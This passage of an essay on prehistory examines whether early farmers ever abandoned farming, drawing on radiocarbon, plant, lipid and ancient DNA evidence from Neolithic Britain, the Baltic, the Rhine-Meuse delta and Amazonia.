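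The curve climbs steeply after 4000 BC. From about 3650 BC, people seem to have eaten more wild food and relied less on cereals, while their numbers were still growing. After 3350 BC the population dropped sharply, and cereals almost disappear for the next nine hundred years. On the mainland, the plant dates imply that the population fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Dates on wild foods fell to 30 per cent of their earlier level, while dates on cereals fell to about 13 per cent and, over three more centuries, to a trace. Because cereals fell so much further than wild foods, population loss cannot explain the whole decline in cereals. Cereal growing reappeared at low levels from about 2450 BC and rose steeply around 1500 BC. The near-absence of cereals lasted about half as long as the 1,800 years that the 2012 paper gives for the whole pastoral period.

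### How far to trust the curve

People who switch from cereals to beef leave fewer charred seeds, so a population curve based only on seeds could fall because diets changed, even if the number of people did not. Stevens and Fuller reply that other researchers got very similar curves after adding dates from bone and charcoal. The largest such collection, in *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017), has more than 30,000 archaeological dates from Britain and Ireland. Stevens and Fuller were also on that team, so the study is not an independent check on their judgement, but it uses far more evidence. When the team divided the islands into four regions, the curves for all four rose after 4000 BC and fell between about 3500 and 3000 BC.

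Bevan and colleagues' curve also covers periods with written records, so we can check it against them. It drops between about AD 1270 and 1450, when the Great Famine and the Black Death caused the population to collapse. But it also has a trough in Roman times, which for England and Wales is almost certainly false. Archaeologists there date Roman sites by coins and pottery and rarely use radiocarbon dating, so the curve reflects what archaeologists choose to radiocarbon-date as well as how many people there were.

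Stevens and Fuller don't think that such habits can explain the Neolithic dip. The period of the great monuments attracts plenty of research money, and archaeologists who dig its sites keep finding and dating hazelnut shells, so domestic rubbish is available. These are good reasons to think the dip is real, but weaker support for its exact depth. Stevens and Fuller concede that archaeologists may have dated the Early Neolithic more heavily than the later Bronze Age, which would make the peak before the fall look too high.

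### The Scottish grain

Rosie Bishop objected that the argument did not fit Scotland. In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* (2015), she examined the Scottish plant remains in detail and concluded that the importance of arable farming probably varied between regions and even between localities. She warned against fitting a single model to such uneven evidence. According to Stevens and Fuller's reply, she listed at least nine sites on the Scottish mainland and six on the islands with sizeable amounts of cereal from secure Late Neolithic layers.

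In their reply, they reviewed thirteen mainland sites, only four of which clearly had more than ten grains. Cowie Road, near Stirling, had four grains, each from a different pit. The richest site, Lairg in the Highlands, had 3,546 grains, but the date came from wood charcoal, and the excavation report is inconsistent about where the charcoal and the grain lay. Stoneyhill Farm had more than 825 grains, mostly barley, and two dates on the barley itself both fell between about 3370 and 3100 BC. The dates from the other two sites with more than ten grains fell between 3400 and 2900 BC. Such finds put the end of cereal growing on the mainland a few centuries later than Stevens and Fuller had, but there is still no confirmed grain for centuries after that.

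Some evidence counted against Stevens and Fuller. One of the thirteen sites, Midmill, reportedly has abundant barley, and they had not seen its main report. They also pointed out a site in East Lothian where two dates on barley hint at some cereal growing between 3000 and 2500 BC. They could not tell whether such farmers had briefly reintroduced cereals or were a few scattered people who had never stopped growing them. When they added 47 dates from Scotland to their own collection, the overall pattern hardly changed.

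Stevens and Fuller had already noted in 2012 that the islands had a different history. From about 3400 BC, dates on barley become more common in the Scottish islands while they decline on the mainland, and the island population seems to have grown as well. Island farming held up until about 2850 BC, when numbers fell there too. A few places on the Scottish islands and mainland have barley from as late as 2600–2500 BC. After that, Stevens and Fuller see "a real possibility of a complete break in farming" even in the north.

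Bishop did not accept the reply. In a rejoinder, *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* (2015), she noted that Stevens and Fuller had modified their original interpretation, and repeated that summed cereal dates are not a suitable measure of changes in the importance of arable farming. Her subtitle asks whether the curves track cultivation or "the archaeology of us", and the false Roman trough is some reason to take that question seriously.

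The best answer to the objection is evidence that doesn't depend on adding up dates. Treasure, Gröcke and colleagues (2019), in *Neolithic Farming and Wild Plant Exploitation in Western Britain*, reviewed the plant remains from 95 Neolithic sites in Wales and also found that cereals became less important in the later Neolithic. They share Bishop's worry that a single account of Britain may hide regional differences, and whether the decline was widespread or local is still an open question in a doctoral project at the University of York. The evidence for a large decline on the mainland is therefore good, but the claim that nobody there grew cereals is much harder to establish, and the East Lothian barley counts against it.

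### Wheat in the pots

A grain survives for five thousand years only if it is charred without burning to ash, and some ways of cooking char grain far more often than others. People can throw hazelnut shells on the fire as waste, while grain usually chars by accident, so shells are more likely to be preserved. This bias would not produce a decline in the cereal record if it stayed constant, but a change in cooking could.

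Hammann, Bishop and colleagues found a way to detect cereals without charred grain (*Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery*, 2022). They studied pots from four crannogs, small artificial islands in lakes, on the Isle of Lewis in the Outer Hebrides. People used these islands between about 3640 and 3360 BC, perhaps for feasts or ceremonies, and dropped large numbers of pots into the surrounding water. The silt kept out oxygen, so traces of food survived in the pottery.

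Hammann and colleagues tested samples from 59 sherds and two burnt crusts for alkylresorcinols, a family of compounds characteristic of cereals. They found the compounds in 16 samples, spread across all four sites, at concentrations below 50 billionths of a gram per gram of pottery. The version that dominates in wheat was almost always the most abundant, and the version that dominates in barley was absent. Barley contains only about a tenth as much of these compounds as wheat, so people may have cooked it in the same pots without leaving a detectable trace. Eight of the 16 samples also held milk fat, seven held no identifiable animal product, and one held meat fat. The most likely dish is a gruel of wheat and milk.

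Charred remains had not shown this. The only cereal grain from the excavations at these crannogs dates to the Middle Bronze Age. Elsewhere in the Outer Hebrides, Neolithic wheat is so scarce that archaeobotanists thought it was a weed in the barley fields, and none of the wheat that Stevens and Fuller dated came from the Scottish islands. Hammann and colleagues suggest that people boiled their wheat, which seldom chars it, and roasted their barley on hot stones, which often does. The absence of charred grain is therefore weak evidence that people didn't grow a crop, and a change from roasting to boiling could look like a change from farming to gathering.

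The pots do not show that people grew cereals during the gap, because they date from before it and come from islands where Stevens and Fuller think cereal growing continued. Cooking could explain the mainland decline only if people nearly everywhere boiled their grain for some nine hundred years and then went back to charring it in the Bronze Age. A fair test would be to look for cereal compounds in waterlogged mainland pots made between about 3000 and 2500 BC. Pots from dry ground would not help, because the compounds probably survive only where there is no oxygen.

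### Why people stopped

Stevens and Fuller blame the weather. The wheat and barley of the first British farmers probably needed a cold spell followed by lengthening days to flower, so people had to sow in autumn and the young plants had to survive the winter. By 4000 BC the winters were mild enough, but a thousand years earlier they had been about one degree colder in southwestern England and at least two degrees colder in the far north.

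Temperatures dropped again between about 3600 and 3350 BC, and parts of Europe became wetter until about 3000 BC. Long rain around harvest time reduces the yield and causes stored grain to spoil. Archaeologists have found no grain pits or raised granaries on the British mainland from just before 3350 BC, so one or two bad years may have left a community with nothing in reserve. At Templevanny Lough in western Ireland, lake sediment shows an especially cool and wet spell between 3360 and 3290 BC, when people left the area and the woods grew back completely.

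Other archaeologists have suggested that soil exhaustion or crop pests caused the decline. Stevens and Fuller reply that long-running field experiments do not show that exhaustion is inevitable, and that serious soil erosion generally appears only in the Bronze Age. They cannot rule out pests or disease. Bevan and colleagues also think climate is the more likely cause, because regions with different local histories declined at the same time, but they accept that overpopulation may have made the decline worse.

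Climate explains the start of the decline better than its length. Warmer weather returned around 3200 BC, yet people on the mainland did not go back to growing much grain. Stevens and Fuller suggest that custom may have prevented cereals from becoming established again, or that the few who grew them never lasted long. Their account of the islands also suggests that climate was not the whole explanation. Facing the same bad weather in the colder north, islanders put more effort into growing and storing barley, the hardier crop, while farmers further south turned to hazelnuts and herding and moved about. The pots from Lewis cast some doubt on the idea that islanders already relied on barley alone, but the contrast between the regions remains.

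Bad harvests probably pushed people out of cereal growing, but they could have resumed it within a few generations and mostly did not. One plausible reason is that there were far fewer people by then, perhaps few enough for cattle and plentiful hazel woods to feed everyone without grain. Charred seeds can't show whether people also preferred living this way.

### What they gave up, and who brought it back

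The people who gave up cereals kept their livestock. When Bevan and colleagues compared dates on different foods, they found that wheat's share collapsed by the end of the Early Neolithic and barley replaced it for a time. Hazelnuts and cattle then became the main foods, and bones of domesticated cattle and pigs are prominent among the dated remains from the Late Neolithic and Early Bronze Age. People probably kept milking too, as people on Lewis had done a few centuries earlier, although the bones alone do not prove it. They lived by herding as well as gathering, so they had not gone back to living by foraging alone. If their herds supplied most of their food, they never left agriculture and gave up only one branch of it.

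Britain's early farmers may also have had less to give up than later farmers. Treasure and colleagues found that small collections of grain were common in Early Neolithic Wales but rich ones were rare, and that farmers there did little intensive manuring. These farmers continued to gather hazelnuts and wild fruit. Across Britain, grinding stones are scarce on Neolithic sites and the skeletons have little tooth decay, which Stevens and Fuller take as a sign that people did not always grind their grain. They think it more likely that people cooked cereals with wild plants, and used cereals mainly in one season.

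Even so, Britain is an awkward case to use against Harari, because the population fell greatly as people gave up cereals. But if it fell evenly to a quarter of its size between 3500 and 3000 BC, it shrank by a little under 0.3 per cent a year. A community of 200 would have lost about one person every two years, through slightly fewer births, slightly more deaths or some families moving away. The real fall was surely less even, with famines in some years, but perhaps no generation faced Harari's choice between farming and starvation.

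When the climate worsened again after about 1000 BC, and once more in the late Middle Ages, the population fell just as badly, according to Bevan and colleagues. But farmers kept growing cereals, rather than largely giving them up for nine hundred years as they had before. They turned to hardier grains and changed how they kept their animals, and in southeastern England during the Iron Age downturn they even grew proportionally more wheat.

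The descendants of Britain's first farmers probably gave up cereals themselves. Bevan and colleagues identify two large movements of people into Britain, one that brought farming and another after the middle of the third millennium BC, and cereals declined between them. The population therefore reversed its own adoption of farming, at least for crops, but on the whole it did not return to cereals. Low levels of cereal growing reappeared around 2450 BC, at the start of the Beaker period, named after a style of pot that spread from the Continent, and newcomers replaced most of the population from about then.

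These newcomers do seem to have increased in number until about 2000 BC, and their cereals gradually displaced wild foods. That partly fits Diamond's account, in which farmers win by growing more food and raising more children. But the people they replaced were already herders, and large-scale arable farming came only around 1500 BC, about a thousand years after the newcomers arrived, so their advantage did not come from dense villages living on grain.

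## The Baltic coast and the Rhine delta, where foraging lasted beside farming

In Britain, the people who largely gave up cereals probably descended from those who had introduced them. East-central Sweden also lost much of its farming in the late fourth millennium BC, and seal hunters lived along its coast for the next thousand years. Ancient DNA can often show whether such hunters were the farmers' descendants or a different people.

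### How ancient DNA tells a changed people from a replaced one

Laboratories extract DNA from a tooth or the dense bone of the inner ear and read it at about a million places where people often differ. Europe's first farmers came from western Anatolia, in modern Turkey. Their ancestors had lived apart from Europe's foragers for so long that the two populations differed at many of those places. Geneticists can therefore estimate which mixture of the two best fits a skeleton's DNA and reject those that fit badly.

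Suppose hunters occupy a valley where farmers lived a century earlier. If the hunters descend from those farmers, the population switched from farming to hunting. If they descend from foragers from elsewhere, the farmers left or died out.

Men inherit the Y chromosome only from their fathers, and everyone inherits mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so if farmer ancestry is more common on the X than on other chromosomes, more of it came from women than from men.

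Ancestry does not show how a person lived. In 1915, peat cutters found a man's remains in a bog at Vittrup in northwestern Denmark. He had died between about 3300 and 3100 BC from at least eight blows to the head. *Vittrup Man* (Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reports that he was closely related to earlier foragers from Norway and Sweden and had no detectable recent farmer ancestry. Isotopes in his teeth point to a childhood in a colder region, on a diet of fish and sea mammals. Near the end of his teens, he began to eat like a farmer, and the bone he formed as an adult reflects that diet.

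Archaeologists therefore combine genomes with chemical evidence of diet. This works only if the farmers and foragers had different ancestors and their bones survive. Acid soils and cremation destroy bone, which leaves gaps in the evidence from both Sweden and Britain.

### Farmers and seal hunters in Sweden

Sweden's first farmers belonged to the Funnel Beaker culture, named after its flared pots. They appeared around 4000 BC with wheat, barley and livestock, and at least some were migrants. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* (2018) reports that an early Funnel Beaker individual from southern Sweden closely resembled the farmers of central Europe genetically, and that later farmers in western Sweden seem to have descended directly from the same population.

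Warmer summers may explain why farming spread north when it did. In *Climate induced human demographic and cultural change in northern Europe*, Warden, Moros and colleagues (2017) used chemical traces of microbes in seabed mud to reconstruct Baltic summer temperatures. They found that summers warmed by about two degrees between roughly 4000 and 3600 BC. Over the same centuries, their curve of radiocarbon dates from 608 archaeological sites rose 3.3-fold, which they interpret as population growth. Each extra degree could have moved the northern limit for cereals by 100 to 150 kilometres.

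The curve peaks around 3550 BC and then declines as summers cool. Warden and colleagues think that cooling reduced harvests and contributed to a resurgence of hunters and fishers. The timing fits only loosely, because in their record the sea remained fairly warm until about 2500 BC and the strongest cooling came after that. By then, hunters had occupied eastern Sweden for about eight hundred years. Like the British one, the population estimate comes from adding up radiocarbon dates, so it has the same weaknesses.

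Whatever the cause, the farmers around Lake Mälaren, west of modern Stockholm, abandoned their inland settlements, and the northern limit of their culture moved south. From about 3300 to 2300 BC, people of the Pitted Ware culture, named after the small pits in its pottery, occupied the region. They lived by the shore, often in huts, and ate mainly seals, fish and seabirds.

The Pitted Ware people studied genetically descended mostly from foragers. Those on the island of Gotland also had some farmer ancestry, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to real mixing with Scandinavian farmers. Farmers and seal hunters lived on Gotland together for more than 500 years, according to *Ancestry, admixture, and pathogens in contemporaneous Neolithic farmers and foragers* (2026), and they differed in ancestry, possessions and food. A few farmers or their children must have joined the hunters, but most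 of the hunters' ancestors had never farmed. The region therefore returned from farming to seal hunting mostly without farmers becoming hunters.

This argument has a gap. *Maritime Hunter-Gatherers Adopt Cultivation at the Farming Extreme of Northern Europe* (Vanhanen, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Pitted Ware genomes came from Gotland, the neighbouring island of Öland and southern Sweden. None came from the district around Lake Mälaren, where the farmers had withdrawn, and no genomes were available from its early farmers either. Before 3300 BC, farmers, local foragers and hunters with ties to Finland lived in that district and influenced each other's pottery, stone tools and house plans. Some families there may have given up their fields and turned to living from the sea. Replacement is the better explanation on present evidence, but by 2019 nobody had tested it around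 Lake Mälaren, where it matters most.

### Barley on the islands

The seal hunters had grain. Vanhanen and colleagues searched 220 soil samples from Sweden, Finland and the Åland Islands between them, and compiled every early radiocarbon date they could find for cereals in the region. Thirty grains from 11 sites dated to between 3300 and 2300 BC, and 20 of those dates were new. Not every grain found was dated. Naked barley, whose grain comes free of its husk, was the most common crop. Barley and wheat also left impressions in the clay of Pitted Ware vessels.

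Crops moved towards the sea around 3300 BC. Before then, the dated grains come mostly from large areas of land south and west of Mälaren. Afterwards, they come from the coast and small islands, including Åland, which people could reach only by crossing about 70 kilometres of open water. Hunters had already been visiting Åland for two thousand years, but archaeologists have found no crops at the two earlier sites examined.

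Vanhanen and colleagues think the seal hunters grew this grain rather than getting it from farmers. The nearest Funnel Beaker settlement at the time was about 370 kilometres from Åland, and the trade in southern flint had dwindled, so there is little evidence of contact between the hunters and farmers. Excavators found pieces of barley ear at Sittesta, a Pitted Ware site on the mainland. People usually threshed this kind of barley before transporting it, so the pieces suggest it was grown locally. Hunters also seem to have stayed at some sites through the growing season. The land was still rising after the ice sheet melted, and by about 3000 BC this had exposed light soils on Åland that people could have tilled.

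The argument is stronger for the mainland than for Åland, where nobody has yet found threshing waste. Trade between farmers and foragers is also plausible. Lucquin, Robson and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of farming on prehistoric culinary practices throughout Northern Europe*, found residues that look like milk fat in 22 per cent of 214 pots made by foragers in the western Baltic before farming arrived there. They suggest that these foragers got dairy products, which spoil much faster than grain, from farmers further south. After about 2800 BC, the hunters may also have got cereals from new neighbours, the herders of the Corded Ware culture, although few crop remains have turned up at the herders' sites.

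However they got their grain, the Pitted Ware people did not depend on it. Animal bones, fats in their pots and isotopes in their skeletons point to a diet mainly from the sea. Vanhanen and colleagues suggest that they saved cereals, along with pork, for feasts. One grave at Ajvide on Gotland held 32 pig jaws, and people at Korsnäs, south of Stockholm, left many pig bones although isotopes show that they lived on seafood. The evidence that pork was feast food is fairly good. The idea that grain was too is a guess by analogy, and the suggestion that people brewed with it has not been chemically tested.

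If they did sow the barley, they practised cultivation for about a thousand years without moving on to agriculture. This is close to what Graeber and Wengrow call play farming, since a failed crop would have spoiled a feast without leaving anyone hungry. But they remained foragers throughout, so they are not an example of farmers giving up farming.

### Danish farmers who hunted more

Denmark may offer a better case of farmers changing course. Archaeologists describe the years from about 2800 to 2350 BC in southern Scandinavia as a period of "de-Neolithisation". *Subsistence and population development* (Johannsen, Laabs et al. 2024) summarises the evidence that people on the island of Zealand partly returned from farming to foraging. Large settlements with thick layers of rubbish disappeared, the forest grew back, and a type of arrowhead common among Pitted Ware hunters became widespread.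 Yet people kept building palisaded enclosures and burying their dead in old Funnel Beaker tombs.

This continuity in customs suggests that the people were largely descended from the earlier farmers, but customs can pass between peoples, so genomes from Zealand would be a stronger test. Forest regrowth shows only that people cleared less land, which they may have done because they had fewer children, moved their herds around, or hunted more.

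At Syltholm Fjord, on another Danish island, bones give more direct evidence of what people ate. *Fishing for millennia* (2026) reports a "short but pronounced resurgence of hunting" around 3000 BC. Archaeologists have not found Pitted Ware settlements on Denmark's southern islands, so the hunters may well have been local farmers, though a few stray finds show that they had distant contacts. Bones of cattle and related animals still outnumbered those of other land animals, so these people seem to have added hunting to farming for a time.

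Farmers on these coasts had never stopped fishing, which would have made such a shift easier. Lucquin and colleagues compared residues from more than 1,000 pots found between the lower Rhine and the eastern Baltic. They detected fats from fish or other aquatic animals in 42 per cent of the samples from foragers' pots and 41 per cent of those from the farming period. Early Neolithic pots from Britain have yielded no such evidence. Residues show what people cooked but not how much of it they ate, and isotopes in Danish skeletons indicate an abrupt change to food from the land when farming arrived. But a farming family that already knew how to catch and cook fish could eat more of it after a poor harvest.

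Lucquin and colleagues think that incoming farmers learned fishing skills from local foragers. They admit that this assumes farmers could easily learn to fish, while foragers could not learn to farm on their own.

Farming in southern Scandinavia recovered strongly after about 2350 BC. People left thousands of flint sickles, built large houses with room for stored crops, and began to grow spelt, which tolerates cold. Johannsen and colleagues estimate that the population peaked around 2100 BC. Some of the new sickles, houses and graves in eastern Denmark followed Swedish models, and there is genetic evidence that people migrated from southern Sweden beginning around 2000 BC. The recovery began before then, so Danish communities may have returned to heavier farming themselves.

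### Herders and foragers in the north-east Baltic

Farming reached Estonia and Latvia much later, when Corded Ware herders arrived around 2800 BC. Much of their ancestry came from the steppe north of the Black Sea, unlike that of the local foragers. Oras, Tõrv and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, examined bones, human isotopes and pottery residues from both groups, and concluded that the two groups lived alongside each other for nearly a thousand years.

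Oras and colleagues conclude that there was "no transition" from foraging to farming in the region in the third millennium BC. They found milk fat in about a tenth of the Corded Ware pots but no clear case of it in the foragers' pots. No confirmed cereal grain from the region is older than the second millennium BC, and livestock came to dominate the animal bones only around 1000 BC.

The herders also hunted and fished. About a third of the Corded Ware samples contained traces of aquatic food, and one man from Ardu in Estonia ate land-based food as a child and more fish as an adult. His diet changed in the opposite direction from Vittrup Man's, but only partially.

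Foragers in the north-east Baltic survived beside farmers for perhaps forty generations, which counts against Harari's third reason why nobody could go back, that a single farming band in a region was enough to overwhelm the rest. However, Harari and Diamond both attribute the farmers' advantage to grain and rapid population growth, and the Baltic farmers were herders who grew little or no grain. Oras and colleagues also caution that researchers still need to work out how large the two populations were and how far one had replaced the other before about 2000 BC. Livestock alone did not drive the foragers out quickly, but their survival was not a reversal, because they had no farming to give up.

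### The wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse

Farmers from central Europe settled the fertile, wind-blown soils of the southern Netherlands and Belgium around 5500 BC. In the rivers, peat bogs, dunes and tidal channels to their north, people kept hunting, gathering and fishing. Archaeologists call the wetland communities of the fifth millennium BC the Swifterbant culture and their successors after 3500 BC the Vlaardingen culture. In part of the area, the Hazendonk group came between the two.

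Reconstructions disagree on whether the wetland people took up farming gradually or late. *Isotope analysis reveals mobility of the earliest cattle herds in northern Europe* (2026) dates the earliest evidence for managing animals and growing crops to about 4240 BC, at Swifterbant sites on river banks. Floods repeatedly covered these sites, so people probably did not live there all year. They still relied heavily on wild food.

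Some archaeologists suspect that the surviving sites give a misleading picture. *High-resolution Bayesian chronology of the earliest evidence of domesticated animals* (2023) sets out three rival models. In the most widely accepted one, farming entered the wetlands slowly over the fifth millennium, after contact with farmers to the south. In another, it arrived quickly around 4000 BC, as it did in Britain and Scandinavia. In the third, farmers settled the coast early, the sea has since destroyed their villages, and the inland sites were only hunting and fishing stations. If so, what looks like a mixed economy may be only the hunting and fishing side of a farming economy.

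Ancient DNA provides some evidence against the idea that the Swifterbant people were simply farmers who had taken up fishing. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, assembled genome-wide data from 112 people who lived in the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany between 8500 and 1700 BC. Ten of them came from Swifterbant sites. A mother and daughter at Nieuwegein had only forager ancestry, and others had 37 to 84 per cent. Over the next 1,500 years, the forager share settled at about 40 to 50 per cent.

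Elsewhere in central and western Europe, the arrival of farming generally cut forager ancestry to less than 30 per cent. Richards and Pala, two members of the research team, write in *Ancient DNA Shatters the Simple Story of Europe's Origins* (2026) that it recovered in some regions, from about 10 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent over one or two thousand years. In the Rhine–Meuse area, a forager share of about half persisted some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe.

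Farmer ancestry entered the wetlands mainly through women. Olalde and colleagues found significantly more of it on the X chromosome than on the other chromosomes. All 43 Early and Middle Neolithic men whose Y chromosomes they could use had lineages typical of earlier foragers, while 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that foraging communities took in women from farming villages, though the genetic data do not show whether the women came willingly. These women may have taught the foragers about crops and animals.

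Of the 112 people in the sample, only 19 come from the Dutch wetlands between the start of farming and the Bell Beaker period. Forty come from a single burial site in Germany and 18 from caves in the Ardennes. Three of the 19 wetland people, from Tiel, had just 20 per cent forager ancestry and were probably newcomers from farming country or their recent descendants. But high forager ancestry appears at many sites along the rivers, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

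The wetland people had therefore not abandoned farming. They were foragers who added some fields and livestock but did not go on to agriculture in the strict sense for about 1,200 years. Their animals may have mattered more than this suggests, since *Specialized cattle farming in the Neolithic Rhine-Meuse Delta* argues for more specialised herding there. Even so, the delta is hard to reconcile with Bellwood's claim that taking up farming was an all-or-nothing step. People could cultivate for forty or fifty generations and still be able to live off the river. Whether any particular village gave up its crops is unknown.

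### The plough and the Bell Beaker newcomers

Farming in the wetlands intensified before the population changed. Around 3000 BC, farmers there began to use the ard, a simple plough that cuts a furrow without turning the soil. Corded Ware pottery came into use in Vlaardingen settlements over the following centuries, but Olalde and colleagues found little ancestry from the migrants who had carried it across much of Europe. Of three people from such settlements, one woman had no steppe ancestry, and the other two had 84 to 88 per cent local ancestry. The sample is very small, but it suggests that local people took up more intensive farming themselves, possibly after learning from neighbours.

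The large genetic change came with the Bell Beaker complex, a set of pots, weapons and burial customs that reached the area around 2500 BC. All 13 Bell Beaker people whom Olalde and colleagues analysed from the Dutch lowlands had mostly Corded Ware ancestry, with only 13 to 18 per cent from local people. This time the newcomers included both men and women. The change may not have been sudden, since several centuries could separate these people from the three earlier ones. It may also have started in the sandy uplands nearby, where Corded Ware people built burial mounds but their bones have not survived.

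The population changed far more than the way of life. The newcomers settled on the same kinds of river banks and dunes as their predecessors and, like them, combined farming with hunting, though farming now supplied more of their living. They did not turn the wetlands into grain fields. They either came from similar country or learned from the locals how to live there.

People from this area then crossed to Britain, where the herders who had largely given up cereals still lived. In 28 Bell Beaker people from Britain, Olalde and colleagues found the same mixture of ancestry as in the Rhine delta, including the distinctive wetland ancestry, and could account for it without any contribution from Britain's earlier farmers. Four others, including the Amesbury Archer, who was buried in a rich grave near Stonehenge, did not fit this pattern and may have had some local ancestors. By the Early Bronze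 Age, about 92 per cent of ancestry in Britain came from the Rhine–Meuse Bell Beaker population and at most 8 per cent from the island's Neolithic people. Overall, newcomers replaced an estimated 90 to 100 per cent of local ancestry.

The Independent's *Study uncovers mysterious origins of ancient migrants who replaced Stonehenge builders* (2026) reports that scientists suspect a disease such as plague, to which the newcomers may have had some immunity. Olalde and colleagues write that they do not know what set off the migration. Violence, disease and unequal birth rates could each have produced the same genetic result. The newcomers continued to use Stonehenge and Avebury. Late Neolithic Britons cremated their dead, leaving almost no usable DNA, so geneticists cannot tell whether they disappeared within a few generations or lived beside the newcomers for much longer.

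## Amazonia, where many peoples grew crops without depending on them

The foragers of the Rhine delta grew some crops for about 1,200 years without becoming farmers in the strict sense. Amazonian peoples kept up mixed economies for several times as long, and some still live that way. Many of their crops are trees or root plants that keep growing untended. A family that leaves such a garden for a season, or even some years, loses much less than one that leaves a wheat field.

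### Early crops, late farming

Southwestern Amazonia, on both sides of the border between Brazil and Bolivia, was one of the world's early centres of domestication. Genetic evidence traces manioc, the peanut and the peach palm to the forests of the upper Madeira and Guaporé rivers. Manioc, also called cassava, is a shrub whose starchy roots now feed at least 500 million people. *Direct archaeological evidence for Southwestern Amazonia as an early plant domestication and food production centre* (Watling, Shock and colleagues, 2018) reports plant remains from Teotonio, a site on the Madeira that people used for most of the time since the last ice age. The remains include manioc, squash and beans, along with tree fruits such as pequiá and guava.

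Squash and manioc were in use even earlier in the Llanos de Mojos, a seasonally flooded plain in northern Bolivia. *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management in the Bolivian Amazon* (Hermenegildo, Prümers and colleagues, 2024) dates these two crops to about 9000 BC and maize to between 4850 and 4500 BC. The early evidence consists largely of phytoliths, microscopic grains of silica that form inside plants and stay in the soil after the plants rot. Phytoliths can show that a plant was present, but they give little indication of how much of it people ate.

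Fausto and Neves (2018), in *Was there ever a Neolithic in the Neotropics?*, estimate that the first permanent settlements in the Amazon appeared about 4,000 years after the first domesticated plants. People on the lower Amazon were making pottery by 5000 BC, but the dark, fertile soils that build up around long-lived villages began to form only around 500 BC. Archaeologists found that people had reshaped whole landscapes, but they found very little sign that the later villagers had intensified their farming, as had been expected in the 1980s. Chiefdoms on Marajó Island, at the mouth of the Amazon, seem to have relied very little on crops.

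Archaeologists can rule out dependence on maize more confidently than dependence on manioc. Manioc leaves few hard parts, and boiling may destroy its starch grains. It also has the same kind of carbon signature as most forest plants, so it is hard to tell from isotopes in human bone whether a village lived on manioc or wild fruit. Some Amazonians may therefore have depended on their gardens more than the evidence shows.

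### Familiarisation

Carlos Fausto, an anthropologist, and Eduardo Neves, an archaeologist, object to describing these economies as an early stage of farming. One count they cite lists 52 Amazonian crops with domesticated populations, 41 with semi-domesticated ones and 45 with "incipiently" domesticated ones. Such labels suggest that every plant was on its way to becoming something like wheat. Fausto and Neves think it more likely that Amazonians had a different relationship with plants, and call this relationship familiarisation.

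They take the idea from the way Amazonians keep pets. Hunters bring home young animals, and their wives raise them like adopted children and sometimes breastfeed them. Nobody eats these animals, and they rarely breed in the village. Freire Setz (1991), in *Animals in the Nambiquara Diet*, likewise found that the Nambikwara of western Brazil regarded their pets as relatives and did not eat them. In familiarisation, a person takes a creature from outside, often by violence, and then turns it into kin by caring for it.

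Fausto and Neves argue that gardeners treat plants in the same way. Among the Wayãpi of northeastern Amazonia, men take a plot from the forest, which they believe has non-human owners. Women then raise manioc there as their children, although the plants also remain a spirit's children. The Krahô of northern Brazil avoid sex and certain foods after planting, and one woman explained that "we consider our gardens as family".

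People with these attitudes also control plant reproduction only loosely. Gardeners grow manioc from cuttings, which are clones of the parent, but seedlings also sprout in old gardens, and people try them out as new varieties. The Kayabi of southeastern Amazonia plant each of their 20 or so kinds of peanut separately and watch for the rare plant that has crossed. The Kuikuro of central Brazil have a spineless form of the pequi, an oily fruit with a spiny stone. The spineless form might sell well, but they plant mixed seed and have no interest in an orchard of that form alone.

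Familiarisation is a good description of how these peoples think about their gardens today, but it is harder to establish whether people thought the same way thousands of years ago. Fausto and Neves admit that applying the idea to the distant past may seem implausible, but argue that peoples in distant regions with unrelated languages share the pattern, which suggests that it is old. However, they think that today's widespread manioc farming may be partly a product of colonisation. Metal axes made it easier to open new plots, enslavement and war kept people moving, and colonists wanted flour. In coastal French Guiana, manioc seems to have replaced maize after the sixteenth century. Ideas about plants could have changed along with the crops. *Nature as Kin* (2024) extends familiarisation to root crops that people grew in managed groves some 10,000 years ago, though no evidence of people's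 attitudes survives from that period.

The term "familiarisation" does not replace domestication in the genetic sense either, since manioc and maize did change under human care. Fausto and Neves claim that Amazonians combined crops with wild foods for thousands of years. That claim matters more for whether farming was reversible, and it would hold even if familiarisation were a recent idea.

### Gardens that turn back into forest

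People in Amazonia usually cut and burn a patch of forest, plant it for a short time, and then let the trees return. The forest that grows back contains more useful trees, especially palms, than the one they cleared, because people have planted some and spared others. The Kuikuro often plant pequi in old gardens for their descendants. Pequi stands start bearing fruit after five to seven years and continue for another 50 to 70. Brazil nut stands take years to start producing and then produce for centuries.

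This makes it hard to say which Amazonian plants are wild. Surveys of the whole basin show that just 227 species account for half of its trees. Six of the ten most common species are palms, all useful to people, although people domesticated only one Amazonian palm, the peach palm. Fausto and Neves suggest that ancient planting and tending may have made these species so common.

That explanation probably does not apply equally everywhere. *Past Fire and Vegetation Change in the Hyperdiverse Forests of the Ecuadorian Amazon* (2024) reports charcoal and phytoliths from five regions that indicate light human activity, mostly within the last 2,000 years, and maize growing at only one site. The share of palms there has also risen and fallen over time, so today's forest is a poor guide to past vegetation.

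Where people left orchards behind, the trees made it easier to stop farming. In the equation of Angourakis and colleagues, old gardens full of palms and fruit trees raise *B*, the number of people that other foods can feed. A group that lost its manioc could still eat from trees its grandparents had planted.

### The Nambikwara

Graeber and Wengrow use the Nambikwara to show that a people could farm for part of the year and forage for the rest. The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss visited them in 1938 and 1939. *Graeber & Wengrow in defiance of Stages & Fairy Tales*, by michaelgheller, reproduces a passage that retells his account. In the rainy season the Nambikwara lived in hilltop villages of several hundred people and gardened. For the rest of the year they scattered into small foraging bands. Chiefs made or lost their reputations on these journeys, when they gave orders in a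 way people would not have accepted in the villages.

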